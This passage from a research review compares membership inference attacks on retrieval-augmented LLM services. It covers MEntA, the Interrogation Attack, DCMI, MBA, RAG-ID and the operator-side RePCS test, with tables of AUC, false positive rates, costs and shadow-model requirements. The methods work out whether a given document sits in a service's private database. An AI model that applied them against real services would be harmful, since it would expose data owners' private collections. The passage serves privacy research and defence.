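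Nguyen and colleagues use an example to explain why they avoided cosine similarity, the measure used in RAG-ID. The document was a study of flame retardants and the age at which girls begin to menstruate. One sentence in the target's answer stated that the excerpts lacked detail about which of these chemicals mimic oestrogen. The answer and document shared a topic, so their similarity was 0.72, above the 0.7 cutoff, but the inference model gave a probability of only 0.24 that the sentence followed from the document. On NFCorpus, replacing the inference model with cosine similarity lowered the AUC for all four target models.

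The same study repeated the Interrogation Attack with five questions per document and the text-only version of DCMI, which uses two. The table shows the AUC averaged over the three document collections, along with the results Naseh and colleagues obtained with 30 questions.

| Target model | Interrogation Attack, 30 questions | Interrogation Attack, 5 questions | DCMI, 2 questions | MEntA, 5 questions |
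|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.985 | 0.829 | 0.885 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.862 | 0.825 | 0.891 |
| Command R 7B | 0.983 | 0.848 | 0.783 | 0.939 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.976 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.797 |

With five questions each, MEntA beat the Interrogation Attack in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. But the Interrogation Attack with 30 questions had a higher AUC than MEntA in all 12. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different retrievers and Naseh and colleagues also had the service rewrite each query. It still suggests that MEntA's advantage is that it needs fewer queries, and that the shadow model's answers were good enough for a very accurate attack.

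Five yes/no questions are too few for an attacker who wants hardly any false positives. In the repeat experiment, the Interrogation Attack found no documents at a false positive rate of 1% in 11 of the 12 cases. This is probably because a target that answers "yes" or "no" at random gets all five right about 3% of the time, so even a perfect score can't meet a limit of 1%. If a target without the document had a 30% chance of producing a supported sentence for each open question, it would succeed on all five only 0.2% of the time. At the 1% limit, MEntA found between 31% and 91% of the documents.

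MEntA is also cheaper. Excluding the cost of writing the questions, Nguyen and colleagues put the cost of the Interrogation Attack at 15 to 65 times that of MEntA, depending on the target model. MEntA asks 5 questions instead of 30, which accounts for a factor of 6. The remaining factor of about 2.5 to 11 comes from the lower price per question, mainly because MEntA has no GPT-4o-mini charges. The saving is small in absolute terms, since the Interrogation Attack cost about a third of a cent per document by this measure.

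MEntA's control experiment without retrieval gave AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 with Llama 3.1, which is no better than guessing. The summary in the query therefore doesn't reveal by itself whether a document is in the database. The model's prior knowledge can still cause false positives, however. If it covers the absent documents as well as the stored ones, the scores without retrieval won't separate the two groups, but it can still raise the scores of absent documents.

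An older attack called MBA also uses the second model to choose the questions. The model picks words in the document that are hard to guess, the attacker blanks them out, and the service has to fill them in. Naseh and colleagues tested MBA with Qwen-2.5-1.5B as the second model, while Nguyen and colleagues used the target's own model. The identical model gave a higher AUC in only 3 of the 12 combinations, all with Phi-4. The two studies differ in other ways, so no firm conclusion is possible, but there is no sign that choosing the questions requires a close match to the target's model.

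### When the operator can turn retrieval off

Operators don't need a shadow for tests of this kind, because they can run their own model with and without the retrieved passages. The test in *RePCS* uses this comparison to find answers in which the model ignored the passages and relied on its training. For each question, the operator compares the token probabilities from the two runs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

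KL = Σ P_with × log(P_with / P_without).

The sum covers the possible tokens at each position in the answer. Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 without passages. If the passages raise this to 0.9, the divergence is 0.37. If they raise it only to 0.55, the divergence is 0.005, and the operator would conclude that retrieval made almost no difference. Comparing the finished texts could miss even the larger change, since the model might well answer "yes" both times.

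The operator sets the threshold by running the test on 500 questions that the model can answer only with retrieval, and taking the 5th percentile of the divergence scores. Live answers that score below the threshold count as memorised.

This setup avoids every kind of mismatch between shadow and target, but it still doesn't completely separate memorised answers from answers to questions that required fresh data. In the experiments, a threshold that caught 95% of the first group also flagged 35.8% of the second. Its creators describe the method as black-box because it doesn't use the model's weights or internal activations, but it needs token probabilities and control over the search, so an ordinary customer couldn't run it.

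### How much resemblance each job requires

The table compares the second model's role in each of these attacks, with RAG-ID as the reference point. The costs were measured on different tasks, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| Method | What the shadow supplies | Must it resemble the target? | Measured cost of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-ID | The target's plain answer to each question | Yes, closely | Mean accuracy drops from above 90% to 61% when only the model is unknown |
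| Shadow attack on solved examples | A conversion from word similarity to probability | Somewhat | Little change in AUC in most cases, more at low false positive rates |
| S-RAG | Labelled examples for training a classifier | Only in how it responds to a retrieved document | AUC drops by 0.015 to 0.024, for one pair of models |
| Interrogation Attack | Correct answers to questions about the document | No, but it must answer accurately | Not measured |
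| MBA | A choice of words that are hard to guess | Probably not | No controlled test |
| DCMI and MEntA | Nothing, as they use no shadow | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| RePCS | Nothing, as the operator runs the target itself without retrieval | Does not apply | Does not apply |
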